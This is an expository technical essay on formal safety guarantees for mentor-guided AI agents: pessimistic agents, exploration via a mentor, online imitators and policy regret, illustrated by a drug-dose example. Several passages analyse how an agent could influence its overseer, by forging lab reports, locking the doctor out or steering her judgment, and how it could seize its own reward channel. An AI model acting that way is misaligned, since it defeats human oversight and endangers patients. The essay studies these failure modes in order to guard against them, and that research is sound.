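*Theorem 11* concerns events, and it requires far less of the mentor. An *event* E is a set of histories that end in an action, and it happens on the step when the history first belongs to that set. An example is "The patient receives more than 25 mg." The event must be simple enough for a program to check within a certain limit on time and memory. The designer only has to choose a list of world-models that covers events of that complexity, and doesn't have to write the program or even think of the event.

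Write μ for the true environment and w(μ) for the weight the agent gives it at the start. Now imagine a second environment, μ_E, that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and pays no reward afterwards. If E is simple enough, μ_E is also on the list. Let c_E be its starting weight divided by w(μ). The theorem gives

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. If μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, it is in the agent's top set, because the models outside that set have a combined weight below 1 − β. While μ_E is in the set, any plan that would cause E immediately has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another action or, if every plan has a value of 0, asks the mentor.

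The guarantee can fail only if the weight of μ falls so low that μ_E may drop out of the set. The martingale argument limits this risk. For example, the chance that the weight ever falls to one tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same argument, without a mentor, to show that the true theory probably stays among those under consideration.

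This limit holds for any policy that chooses the actions, so the proof does not need a fixed mentor. The mentor could follow a rule that is not on the list, change rules halfway through, react to questions or even try to cause harm. The proof does need each action to have the same consequences no matter who chooses it. Private information about the patient breaks this condition. Then no world-model on the list describes the true environment, and w(μ) has no meaning.

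### How much caution the theorem needs

Suppose β is 0.999, w(μ) is 0.5 and c_E is 2⁻ᵏ. c_E would have that value if the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit of program and the check for E takes k bits. The bound is then 1 − 0.001 · 2ᵏ⁺¹.

For k = 5, the agent respects the precedent with probability at least 0.936. For k = 8, this lower bound falls to 0.488. For k = 9, there is no guarantee, because μ_E starts with a weight of about 0.00098, which is less than 1 − β, so the agent may leave it out of the set from the first step.

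Nine bits is very short for a description of anything a hospital would worry about. With k = 20, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within about 5 billionths of 1. When Cohen announced the work online, he wrote that more complex events need a higher β, and that he was unsure how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for confidence in its safety. At that level, the agent might never become much better than a human.

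Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w(μ) by letting the mentor take the first N actions and using what the agent has learned as its new prior. This helps very little in this example, because w(μ) can at most double, a gain of one bit. A long start under the mentor also weakens the guarantee. Every event that happens in those N steps becomes a precedent, so the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it.

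Under the theorem, the figure of 0.936 applies to all events with k up to 5 together, because failures on all events of a given simplicity have the same cause, a fall in the weight of μ. The chances of failure therefore don't add up from one event to the next.

### Actions the mentor would never take

Corollary 12, which Cohen and Hutter call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", applies Theorem 11 to the event that someone takes an action the mentor would never take in that situation. If a program in the permitted class can decide whether the mentor's probability for an action is exactly 0, then the chance that the agent never takes such an action goes to 1 as β approaches 1. The theorem's exemption for the mentor's actions doesn't matter here, because by definition the mentor never takes such an action.

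This solves the deterministic version of the dose example. The doctor who always repeats yesterday's dose gives every change a probability of 0. For β close enough to 1, the program will probably never change the patient's dose from 10 mg.

With a human mentor, the corollary may exclude very little. If a doctor mistypes one order in ten million, and the error could produce any dose, then there is no dose she would never order. The corollary doesn't distinguish an order she would give once in a lifetime from one she gives every morning.

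In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examine a more common way to pursue the same aim, in which developers train an agent to maximise reward but penalise it for departing from a base policy that predicts what trusted humans would do. They prove that the penalty can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator. After a simple event that has never happened before, the imitator is unsure what the humans would do, so the agent can switch to a nearly optimal plan and incur only a small penalty, even if no human demonstrator would ever behave that way. The pessimistic agent has a reason to avoid such an event because it considers worlds in which the event ends all reward.

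### How the dose can still reach 25.5 mg

In the random version of the dose example, the doctor might raise the dose on any chart, so Corollary 12 permits every step of the program's increase from 10 mg to 25 mg.

Theorem 11 is stricter. "The dose exceeds 10 mg" is a simple event, and so is "the dose exceeds 10.5 mg". If β is high enough to cover all such events, the program will probably never give a dose higher than any the patient has already received. The doctor can still give a higher dose, and the program can then repeat it.

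Suppose the program's models all predict that higher doses work better, at least up to the current record. The program then keeps the patient at the record dose. Whenever it asks the doctor, she starts from that dose and has a one-in-three chance of setting a new record. If she lowers the dose instead, the program returns to the record the next day. Going from 10 mg to 25.5 mg takes 31 new records, which require about 93 questions on average. Working alone, the doctor would typically take several years to reach 25.5 mg, because she lowers the dose as often as she raises it.

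The theorem holds throughout because the doctor sets every record, including the one that harms the patient. Corollary 7 doesn't prevent this either, because it guarantees that questions become rarer over time but doesn't limit their total number.

The agent has no incentive to push the doctor into harming the patient. In *Corollary 14*, Cohen and Hutter show that, with the same probability as in Theorem 11, an unprecedented event can't raise the agent's pessimistic value even if it happens indirectly. But the agent also has no reason to avoid 25 mg. It plans as if it will choose every future action itself, so it never considers that it might ask tomorrow and the doctor might order 25.5 mg. The query rule does take into account what the doctor would do, but usually in a randomly drawn world where the higher dose is harmless.

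The paper gives an example with the same structure. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns ½. An observer watches the choices and tries to decide whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% certain of a bias. Cohen and Hutter show that with the pessimistic agent, the observer reaches that certainty with probability 1, however high β is. They conclude that no amount of pessimism makes the agent indistinguishable from its mentor.

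By Theorem 11, if β is very close to 1, the agent in this example is unlikely to make the choice that finally convinces the observer. The observer still becomes convinced, so the mentor almost certainly makes that choice. The agent chooses heads often enough to bring the observer close to certainty, and then a fair flip by the mentor is enough.

The total risk of a catastrophe E is therefore at most

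(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)) + P(the mentor is the first to cause E)

and a higher β reduces only the first term. The second depends on the situations in which the agent asks. Cohen and Hutter observe that people might trust a mentor not to wander into a complicated failure, even if the mentor couldn't recognise it. That may be reasonable for a mentor who works alone. To conclude that the agent is safe, though, one needs a mentor who is safe on every history the agent can reach, which is close to what Kosoy assumes explicitly.

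### Whether a change in the mentor can be a protected event

Theorem 11 covers every event that is simple enough, which includes some of the ways the program could influence the doctor. Forging a laboratory report, locking the doctor out of the chart and sending her questions to someone else all start with an identifiable action. If that action is simple to describe and has never happened before, a program with a high enough β will probably not take it. The designer does not need to have thought of forgery, whereas Kosoy's algorithm would need a hypothesis in which forgery corrupts the doctor's advice.

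A change in how the doctor answers is much harder to protect against. One example is the event "her last 100 answers contain twice as many increases as her first 100". The history does not show which actions were hers, so this event cannot be checked unless someone marks them. Even with the marks, the event first happens when she gives one more answer, and the theorem exempts that action because she chooses it. The same is true of any event that consists of the mentor's own answers.

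The event would have to be something the program does earlier that makes the change likely. In his announcement, Cohen points out that taking an action which eventually causes E with at least a certain probability is itself an event, and it happens as soon as the agent acts. He adds that this event may be too complex for the theorem to cover, even when E is not.

Such an event is easy to work out for the random doctor because her rule is so simple. Suppose the program must not raise the dose to a level from which she would have more than a 1% chance of exceeding 25 mg in the next 30 days on her own. Her chance is about 0.7% from 19.5 mg and about 1.4% from 20 mg, so the event is a first dose of 20 mg, and we can use the theorem to keep the program from taking that step. For a real doctor, a world-model would need far more than nine bits to predict how months of charts affect her judgment.

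Even then, the choice of 1% causes a problem. The program can raise the dose to 19.5 mg without causing this event, and if it asks for help there, the doctor may order 20 mg herself. A lower threshold gives the program less room to raise the dose, but the doctor is more likely to have crossed it already. At the extreme, the event could be any action that increases her chance of ordering a harmful dose. She causes that event the first time she raises the dose from 10 mg to 10.5 mg, perhaps on the first day, and after that the program is free to do the same.

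A precedent also never expires. Rohin Shah, in a comment on the announcement, described a big red button that the agent won't push unless it has seen the mentor push it. A single push by the mentor, for a good reason, sets the precedent. A narrower event may still be unprecedented, such as pushing the button at night or exceeding 25 mg in a patient with weak kidneys. But each extra condition makes the event more complex, and in the example above, three extra bits of complexity reduced the guarantee from 0.936 to 0.488.

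Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward. The agent may consider two models, one in which its reward depends on which keys someone presses and one in which it depends on how satisfied the operators are. If both models are in its top set, taking over the keyboard looks bad because it would leave the operators unsatisfied. Cohen and Hutter do not claim that this argument is conclusive. It depends on the operators disliking what the agent does. If the agent can gradually make them easier to satisfy, both models predict a high reward, and a pessimistic agent has no reason to stop.

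### A successor that needs no model of its mentors

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design a simpler agent with a stronger performance guarantee. It has one or more mentors, whose policies may again depend on the whole history. The agent keeps no beliefs about the mentors, so their policies don't have to be on a list of candidates.

The real environment pays rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is large. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new. It maximises expected reward rather than reward in the worst of a set of possible worlds. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands the next step to a mentor. To explore, it also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and lets a mentor act for ln t / (6(1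 − γ)) steps.

Corollary 6 gives no rate, but Ebtekar and Cohen prove regret of order T^(2/3+ε) against the best mentor, for any ε > 0. They still measure each mentor from the agent's own history, so the regret does not count the effects of past influence. The rate is also slow in practice. After a million steps with γ = 0.9, a run of mentor steps starts with probability 1% and lasts about 23 steps, so the mentors still take nearly a fifth of all steps.

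Ebtekar and Cohen describe the 2020 bound as looser because it also depends on the complexity of the environment. The safety result again concerns simple events that have not happened before. The agent will not be the first to cause such an event when it acts for itself, but a mentor still can, so the random doctor poses the same problem. If she takes over at the record dose for 23 steps, she raises the record by about 1.3 mg on average. If the agent returns to the record after each run, about a dozen runs would take the patient from 10 mg to a harmful dose.

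## Mentor-guided exploration and online imitation

The pessimistic agent can match its mentor and still bring a patient's dose to 25.5 mg, because its guarantee compares the two from whatever chart the program has produced. Two other designs also let the mentor react to the whole history. Mentee, a reward-seeking agent that leaves exploration to its mentor, has the same kind of benchmark and the same weakness. The imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda is compared with a run in which the mentor makes every choice from the start, and it doesn't try to do better than the mentor.

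### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Cohen and colleagues show why an asymptotically optimal agent, which has to succeed in every computable environment, must take dangerous risks. Suppose the agent tries a course of action n times and then never again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. In that environment the agent never gets the reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

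To avoid this, it has to try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable, recurring situation. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test, for example, whether it could fly by jumping from high enough, an idea one of the authors had as a child but never tried.

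An agent that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs can decide that an experiment is no longer worth the reward it gives up. In an example from the paper, action 0 always gives a reward of ½, while action 1 gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards or, with probability ½, never. Trying action 1 once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected value of another attempt is at most about 0.455, so it does better to stop, though it may then never learn whether action 1 would have given a reward of 1.

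### How Mentee decides when to ask

Mentee maximises expected reward when it acts alone, and it explores only by letting the mentor act. It has a list of possible environments and a list of possible mentor policies, and it updates its beliefs about the mentor's policy only when it sees the mentor choose an action. Its prior over both lists must have finite entropy.

At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn if the mentor took over for m steps. "Learning" here means the expected change in its beliefs about the environment and the mentor together, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Write I(m, k) for the estimate it made k steps ago. Then

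P(defer) = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · I(m, k)}

where m runs over the positive whole numbers, k runs from 0 to m − 1 (or back to the start of the run), and the designer chooses η.

If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects one unit of information from a single day with the doctor, the term for m = 1 adds 5 percentage points to its chance of deferring. The sum includes longer periods because Mentee can learn some things only after the mentor has acted several times in a row. It includes earlier estimates so that the chance of deferring doesn't drop before a promising period is over.

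### What the proof needs from the mentor

Cohen and colleagues prove that P(defer) goes to 0 and that

lim inf (V_Mentee(hₜ) − V_mentor(hₜ)) ≥ 0 as t → ∞

both with probability 1, provided the agent's planning horizon stays bounded. Both values start from Mentee's own history hₜ. As with the pessimistic agent, the result gives no rate.

The proof relies on Mentee starting with finite uncertainty, which means it can gain only finite information. If the chance of deferring exceeded some fixed level infinitely often, Mentee would keep expecting to learn a fixed amount, and the mentor would keep control for long enough to teach it with at least a fixed probability. Mentee would then gain infinite information, which is impossible. So Mentee must eventually have almost nothing left to learn from the mentor. It can then predict accurately what following the mentor would lead to, and it would switch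 to the mentor's plan if that plan were better.

This budget is an average over all of Mentee's candidates. To get a bound for the real mentor, the proof divides by the joint weight of the true environment and the true mentor policy, so the limit on exploration is proportional to the initial entropy divided by that weight. A later step divides by the lowest value the weight ever reaches. If the mentor's policy is not among the candidates, the weight is zero and neither step works.

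Suppose every candidate doctor prescribes from today's blood reading alone. The real doctor does the same on most days, but she switches a patient to a better drug after a full week at 12 mg. One candidate may fit every answer Mentee has seen. Mentee then expects to learn nothing from an eight-day handover, stops asking, and may never see the better drug.

Mentee's record does include who chose each action, so a doctor who becomes less careful with every question can be on the list. The proof then holds only if the world-models don't use who chose each action, as with the pessimistic agent.

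The paper gives no guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because Mentee may generalise badly when it acts alone. For the patient who has never had more than 12 mg, under the same models A, B and C, the expected value of 12.5 mg is at least 0.675, against 0.60 for staying at 12 mg. Mentee therefore raises the dose, even though it sees a 7% chance that this ends all reward. A sufficiently cautious worst-case planner would have stayed at 12 mg. Asking the doctor is then no safer than the doctor's own decisions at the dose Mentee has reached.

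Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The experiment does not test what happens when the agent influences its mentor, because this mentor's behavior depends only on the current square.

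### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

An imitator tries to act as the mentor would, without judging whether the results are good. Its small errors can grow into large ones. Cohen and colleagues recount that Ross and Bagnell studied imitators with an error rate of ε per action in the situations a demonstrator creates. When the imitator's own actions create the situations, the upper bound on its error rises to T²ε over an episode of T steps. Earlier theory relied on starting a new episode after each failure, but a new episode can't undo harm to a patient.

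The new imitator never restarts. It has a countable list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, each of which may depend on the whole history. At every step, it does the following:

1. It updates the weights of the candidates by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it.
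3. For each action a, it takes the lowest probability that any candidate it has kept gives to a, and chooses a itself with that probability.
4. These probabilities add up to 1 or less. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two candidate models of the doctor remain. The first lowers, repeats or raises the dose with probability 1/3 each. The second lowers or repeats it with probability 1/2 each and never raises it. The program then lowers the dose, repeats it or asks the doctor, with probability 1/3 each, and never raises the dose itself. If the first model is correct, the dose goes up with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, when the program asks and the doctor raises it, and goes down with probability 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9.

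As long as the true policy is among the candidates the program keeps, every action a satisfies

P(a under the imitator) ≤ (1 + θ) · P(a under the demonstrator)

The program's own share cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability, because the program takes a minimum over values that include that probability. Asking adds at most θ times the same probability. In the example, the decrease equals the limit, since 4/9 is 4/3 of 1/3.

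*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes a related rule for reward-seeking agents, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", to avoid the failure it proves for ordinary Bayesian imitators. Its experiments fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning suggest that the failure could matter in practice. Such a rule alone would not stop the random doctor's climb to 25 mg, for the same reason as Corollary 12. The imitator also has to match the doctor's probabilities.

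### How often the imitator asks

Let w be the initial weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of actions, and define

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the whole infinite run is at most s. The expected number of questions in the first T steps is therefore at most s^(1/3) · T^(2/3), so the query rate goes to zero. Two of the three factors of θ come from the squared disagreement among good candidates, which has a finite total only on steps where the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice. The third factor is the probability of seeing that choice, which is also θ.

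The program keeps the true policy among its candidates for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. The designer therefore has to guess w and set α well below it. A smaller α makes the program more reliable, but the bound on questions grows in proportion to 1/α.

In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly don't follow the pattern they want. The imitator has about half a million candidates, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, out of some 12,000 restaurant requests, and no client quit. With equal initial weights, s would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the bound is far too loose to predict how often the imitator asks.

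The program asks only when its candidates' predictions differ, so it depends on having the right candidates. Suppose the doctor learns of a new risk after a year and stops raising doses, but no candidate allows for such a change. By then the candidates all predict that she raises the dose one day in three. The program hardly ever asks, so it is unlikely to discover that she has changed.

If the list includes a doctor who changes on day 366, that candidate has made the same predictions as the unchanging doctor all year, so their relative weights are the same as on day 1. If the changing candidate's weight was high enough for the program to keep it, the program will start asking for help on day 366.

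### What the bound allows in the dose example

The last theorem in the paper limits the probability of a bad event within t steps. Let p be the probability of that event if the demonstrator makes every choice, and let z = t²s/(27p). Then

P(bad event, and the true policy is never dropped) ≤ t²s / (ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3)))³

The limit goes to zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³.

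For the random doctor, the climb from 10 mg to 25 mg in 30 days has a probability p of about 5 in 10¹⁵. With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is about 7 × 10¹⁵ and the formula gives about 2.6 × 10¹³, which is far above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability. Even if w and α were both 1, the most favourable values possible, the result would be 2.6. At best, an event within 30 days would have to be rarer than about 1 in 10²⁰ for the theorem to limit its probability at all. No possible event is that rare for the random doctor, because each sequence of 30 orders has a probability of about 5 in 10¹⁵.

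An earlier step in the same proof gives a more useful limit. The factor 1 + θ is never more than 2, so over 30 days the program can multiply the doctor's probability by at most 2³⁰, which gives a limit of about 5 in a million. For this doctor, the factor is at most 5/3 per day, which reduces the limit to about 2 in 100 million. If the program asks with probability 0.1 every day, the factor over the month is about 17 and the limit is about 8 in 10¹⁴.

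Each of these figures also needs α/w added to it, the risk that the program drops the true policy. With the values above, this risk is 1%, far more than the rest. Reducing α to 10⁻⁸ would lower it to one in a million but make s a trillion times larger. So the proof does limit the climb for a doctor who reacts to past doses, but the limit is far higher than 5 in 10¹⁵.

Mentee has no comparable limit. If it took the patient to 25 mg, its theorem would from then on compare it with a doctor who also starts from 25 mg. The theorem covers only the long run, so it doesn't constrain behaviour in the first month. The imitator's errors have to be small from the beginning, because early errors could take it to charts the doctor would almost never produce. If she saw a chart at 25 mg, she would still order 25.5 mg one time in three, but the imitator is very unlikely to show her one within a month.

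The deterministic doctor never changes the dose, so p is zero for any event that requires a change. The limit is then zero too, and the imitator keeps the patient at 10 mg unless it drops the true policy.

The program also copies the doctor's faults. Over several years, the random doctor's dose drifts far from 10 mg, so harmful doses are no longer rare in the benchmark. The program's run may also increasingly differ from the doctor's. The paper's upper bound on the KL divergence between the two runs grows as t^(2/3), so the average difference per step goes to zero, but the total may keep growing.

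### A demonstrator who ignores who chose

The limits on bad events and on divergence, which both apply to whole runs, also assume what Cohen and colleagues call *fairness*. The demonstrator may react to past actions and observations, but not to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose those actions, and the environment must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The bound on questions and the imitator's convergence to the demonstrator's policy do not need this assumption.

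Suppose the doctor raises the dose with probability 1/3 if she chose yesterday's dose herself, but with probability 0.9 if the program chose it, because she assumes it had a good reason. The program can learn this rule perfectly. Once it makes nearly all the choices, it raises the dose on about nine days in ten, as she would. The chance of 30 increases in a row is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, compared with 5 in 10¹⁵ when she works alone. The program copies her accurately on charts that record its own choices, but no such charts occur when she makes every choice.

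A doctor who gets better with each question she answers is also unfair in this sense, because her behaviour depends on how often the program asks. So is a doctor who loses her skill because the program seldom asks. In the benchmark run the doctor makes every decision, so her skill would not change in the same way.

Private information can violate the other half of the assumption. In the earlier example of the unseen blood test, 15 mg gives better results when the doctor chooses it than when the program does, so the environment is unfair even if she never looks at who chose the earlier doses.

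### Rare traps

Kosoy remarked in an online discussion that her delegative agents already asked for help when plausible models disagreed. Cohen asked whether anything limited the probability of her agent falling into a trap if the advisor did so with probability 10⁻⁹. She confirmed that nothing did, because her 2019 theorem requires the advisor's probability of an unsafe action to be exactly zero. Once her agent thinks the advisor might take an action, it can take that action as often as it looks profitable. The imitator would take the unsafe action with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ on any one step, as long as it keeps the advisor's true policy among its candidates.

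Kosoy said her result would extend easily to an advisor that takes an unsafe action with small probability δ, provided δ was far below its probability of taking a nearly optimal one. Cohen wanted to limit the ratio of the agent's risk to the advisor's without requiring the designer to know how likely each trap was. In his design, the designer only has to guess the weight of the true policy to set α.

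Kosoy replied that the two designs have different aims. Hers aims for nearly optimal performance, which the advisor doesn't achieve, so she has to assume more. The inverse version of her theory does allow small risks. The advisor's risk on each step is roughly e^(−β), and the agent's risk over a planning horizon of t steps is at most roughly t^(2/3)/β. If the horizon is a million steps and β is 100,000, the advisor's risk per step is practically zero, while the limit on the agent's risk is about 10%. Kosoy agreed that this relates the two risks, but not as a ratio.

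### The weight of the true policy

All the imitator's bounds depend on w, and a longer list of possible reactions makes w smaller. If each extra bit in the description of the doctor's rule halves w, and the designer halves α to keep α/w the same, each bit multiplies s by 16. A general theory of how months of charts affect a doctor's judgment would take a great many bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator make the first N choices. This would raise the weight of the true policy quickly if many candidates make wrong predictions early, but hardly at all if the wrong candidates differ from it only later.

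Cohen announced the paper in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where he wrote that he expected much tighter bounds to be possible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with a hard case in which there are N equally likely candidates, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong candidates recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one wrong candidate objects to the correct action and the rest support it. The program can't tell which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w, and Christiano thought that w for a real person was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

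Cohen agreed that no bound could avoid this case and that his own was worse, but he thought the case was unrealistic because most wrong candidates would fail early on ordinary predictions. He expected the deciding factor to be the weight of the true policy relative to candidates that predict well and then err deliberately at a chosen moment. Kosoy sketched an algorithm for the case where the person is deterministic, and the number of questions it asks depends mainly on this ratio. Christiano accepted the sketch for that case, but thought there was a significant chance that the deliberately misleading candidates outweighed the true policy by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

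In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that a sufficiently advanced program trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016, and conclude that the arguments are mistaken. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, a designer using the imitation bounds still has to estimate w for a particular doctor, and the 2022 paper offers no general way to do that.

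## Mentors with short memories or few changes of mind

Several of the theorems so far compare the agent with the mentor as she is now, so they ignore any earlier influence the agent had on her. Counting that influence requires working out what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) made this comparison precise in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They proved that no learner can do well on this measure against an opponent with unlimited memory, but that learning is possible if the opponent remembers only the last few steps.

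### Policy regret

In their model, a learner chooses one action per round for T rounds and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 each time. It sees that loss but not the losses the other actions would have produced. The loss in round t is fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), a function of every action so far, and an opponent fixes all these functions before the game starts. So the opponent is fixed in the same sense as a history-based mentor.

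Ordinary regret compares the learner with another sequence of actions, y₁ to y_T, by changing only the latest action in each round:

Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ)

The second sum describes something that could never happen, because the opponent would be reacting to one sequence while the learner secretly played another. *Policy regret* uses the loss the learner would really have suffered by playing the other sequence from the start:

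Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min Σ fₜ(y₁, …, yₜ)

The first sum is an expected value, and the minimum runs over a chosen class of sequences. In the main results, each of these sequences repeats a single action throughout.

A learner can keep its ordinary regret low by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose the opponent responds to one action by setting the loss of every action to 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action loses 1 per round, but its regret stops growing because any other action would have lost just as much in those rounds. The program that kept a patient above 25 mg for most of a year had low regret in its own states for the same reason.

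### An opponent who never forgets

To prove the impossibility result, Arora and colleagues take any learner and an action y that it plays first with positive probability p. The opponent assigns zero loss in the first round. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y and 0 otherwise, regardless of the learner's later actions. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while repeating any other action from the start would have given zero loss. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T. Ordinary regret is zero because, within each round, all actions have the same loss.

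A learner with two actions must give one of them a probability of at least ½ on its first move. An opponent who punishes that action can make the learner lose about half of a million rounds on average, because the first move determines the outcome of every round, as in Kosoy's pair of environments.

Less extreme opponents can cause the same problem for particular algorithms. EXP3, a standard algorithm for this kind of game, keeps a probability for each action. If the opponent calculates these probabilities and sets each action's loss equal to its current probability, EXP3 ends up choosing almost uniformly and its total loss grows in proportion to T. If the learner had repeated any single action instead, its average loss would have gone to zero.

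### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

An opponent has *bounded memory* if the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. A penalty for switching actions is an example with m = 1.

Against such an opponent, the learner can use an ordinary algorithm but hold each of its choices for a block of τ rounds. At the end of the block, the algorithm receives the average loss and treats it as the result of one round. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the repeated action and charges what that action would have cost if the learner had played it from the start. So earlier choices can affect only the first m rounds. If R(J) is the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds and τ is greater than m, then

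policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + m · T/τ + τ

The first term grows with τ because the algorithm makes fewer decisions and learns more slowly. The second is the regret from starting T/τ blocks, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. If R(J) grows as J^q, the best choice is to let τ grow as T^((1−q)/(2−q)). The first two terms then both grow as T^(1/(2−q)), which agrees with the rate in the paper. For EXP3, q is ½, so the policy regret grows at most as T^(2/3).

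With two actions, a million rounds and m = 1, EXP3's regret bound of √(7Jk ln k) for k actions leads to about 21,300 blocks of about 47 rounds each. The first two terms are about 21,300 each, so the policy regret is at most about 42,700, or 4.3% of the largest possible loss. If the opponent had no memory, EXP3 would need no blocks and its bound would be about 3,100.

A longer memory raises the bound. With m = 7 and the same blocks, the bound is about 171,000. A designer who knows that m is 7 can reduce it to about 77,000 by using blocks of about 270 rounds.

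The benchmark here is still a single action repeated forever, whereas a mentor gives different answers to different inputs. One could treat each candidate mentor policy as an action and follow it for a whole block, but with 1,000 candidates and m = 1 the bound is about 729,000 out of a million. Arora and colleagues also allow the benchmark to switch actions up to s times, which adds sτ to the bound if the underlying algorithm can compete with such sequences. According to *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022), in some games no learner can efficiently minimise regret against the best sequence of any kind, even if the opponent has bounded memory.

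### Why blocks don't protect against catastrophe

The term m · T/τ is acceptable if each loss is a wasted round, but it is a serious problem if a loss can be fatal, because the agent must survive the start of every block while the opponent is still reacting to its previous choice. In the example with 21,300 blocks, if each start carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is less than one in a billion. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per start would have to be below about one in two million.

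Longer blocks mean fewer starts, but they also mean that the agent holds a dangerous action for longer before reconsidering it.

More fundamentally, the effects of a catastrophe never fade. If a patient dies in round 5, the death affects every later round, so no finite m describes the situation. Arora and colleagues compare their memory limit to Ryabko and Hutter's earlier assumption that the environment allows rapid recovery from mistakes, and both assumptions exclude traps.

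### A doctor who looks back one day

The doctor in the dose example looks only at yesterday's dose, but her memory is unbounded in the sense that the theorem requires, because yesterday's dose carries the effect of every earlier change. In the deterministic version, suppose the program can either ask her or add 0.5 mg. If it asks every day, the patient gets 10 mg forever. If it adds 0.5 mg on the first day and then asks every day, the patient gets 10.5 mg forever. After a year, the program has taken the same action for 364 days in a row in both runs, but the doses still differ, and they will differ after any number of days.

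The random doctor doesn't help either, because on average the dose remains 0.5 mg higher than it would have been without the program's increase.

Blocks therefore fail here, because each block of asking starts from the dose the previous block left, and asking never brings the patient back to 10 mg. The program could erase its influence by giving 10 mg for a day, but it would have to know that 10 mg was right.

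The doctor would need a tendency to correct the dose. Suppose she moves it 0.5 mg closer to 10 mg every time the program asks. If the dose always stays between 5 and 15 mg, ten days of asking restore it to 10 mg, and her answers are then the same as if the program had asked from the beginning. The proof of the block theorem uses the memory limit only while the learner repeats the benchmark action. So with m = 10, the proof works for this doctor if the benchmark is to ask every day.

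### People who adapt to robots

Experiments on people working with robots give some evidence about real people's memories. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, proposed that people judge what a robot is trying to do from its last few actions. Their model assumes that each person follows a *mode*, or way of doing the task. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of moving a table clockwise or counter-clockwise. If the robot seems to follow a different mode, the person switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps the same mode.

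Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested a version of this model with 51 people, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Each participant first said which bottle the robot should pick up, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. Participants did the task three times with one of three robots:

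- one followed the participant's preference;
- one estimated how adaptable the participant was, and headed for the better bottle unless the participant seemed stubborn;
- one always went to the better bottle, regardless of the joystick.

In at least one of the three trials, 12 of the 16 participants with the second robot guided the arm to the bottle they had not originally chosen, compared with only 2 of 17 with the first robot. Only one of the participants who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. So the robot changed the instructions people gave it. It led them to a better goal because the researchers had told it which goal was better, but nothing in the model makes people less willing to follow a robot towards a worse one.

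The participants might not have noticed a problem. They trusted the second robot more than the one that ignored them, and the researchers found no significant difference in trust between it and the one that simply obeyed.

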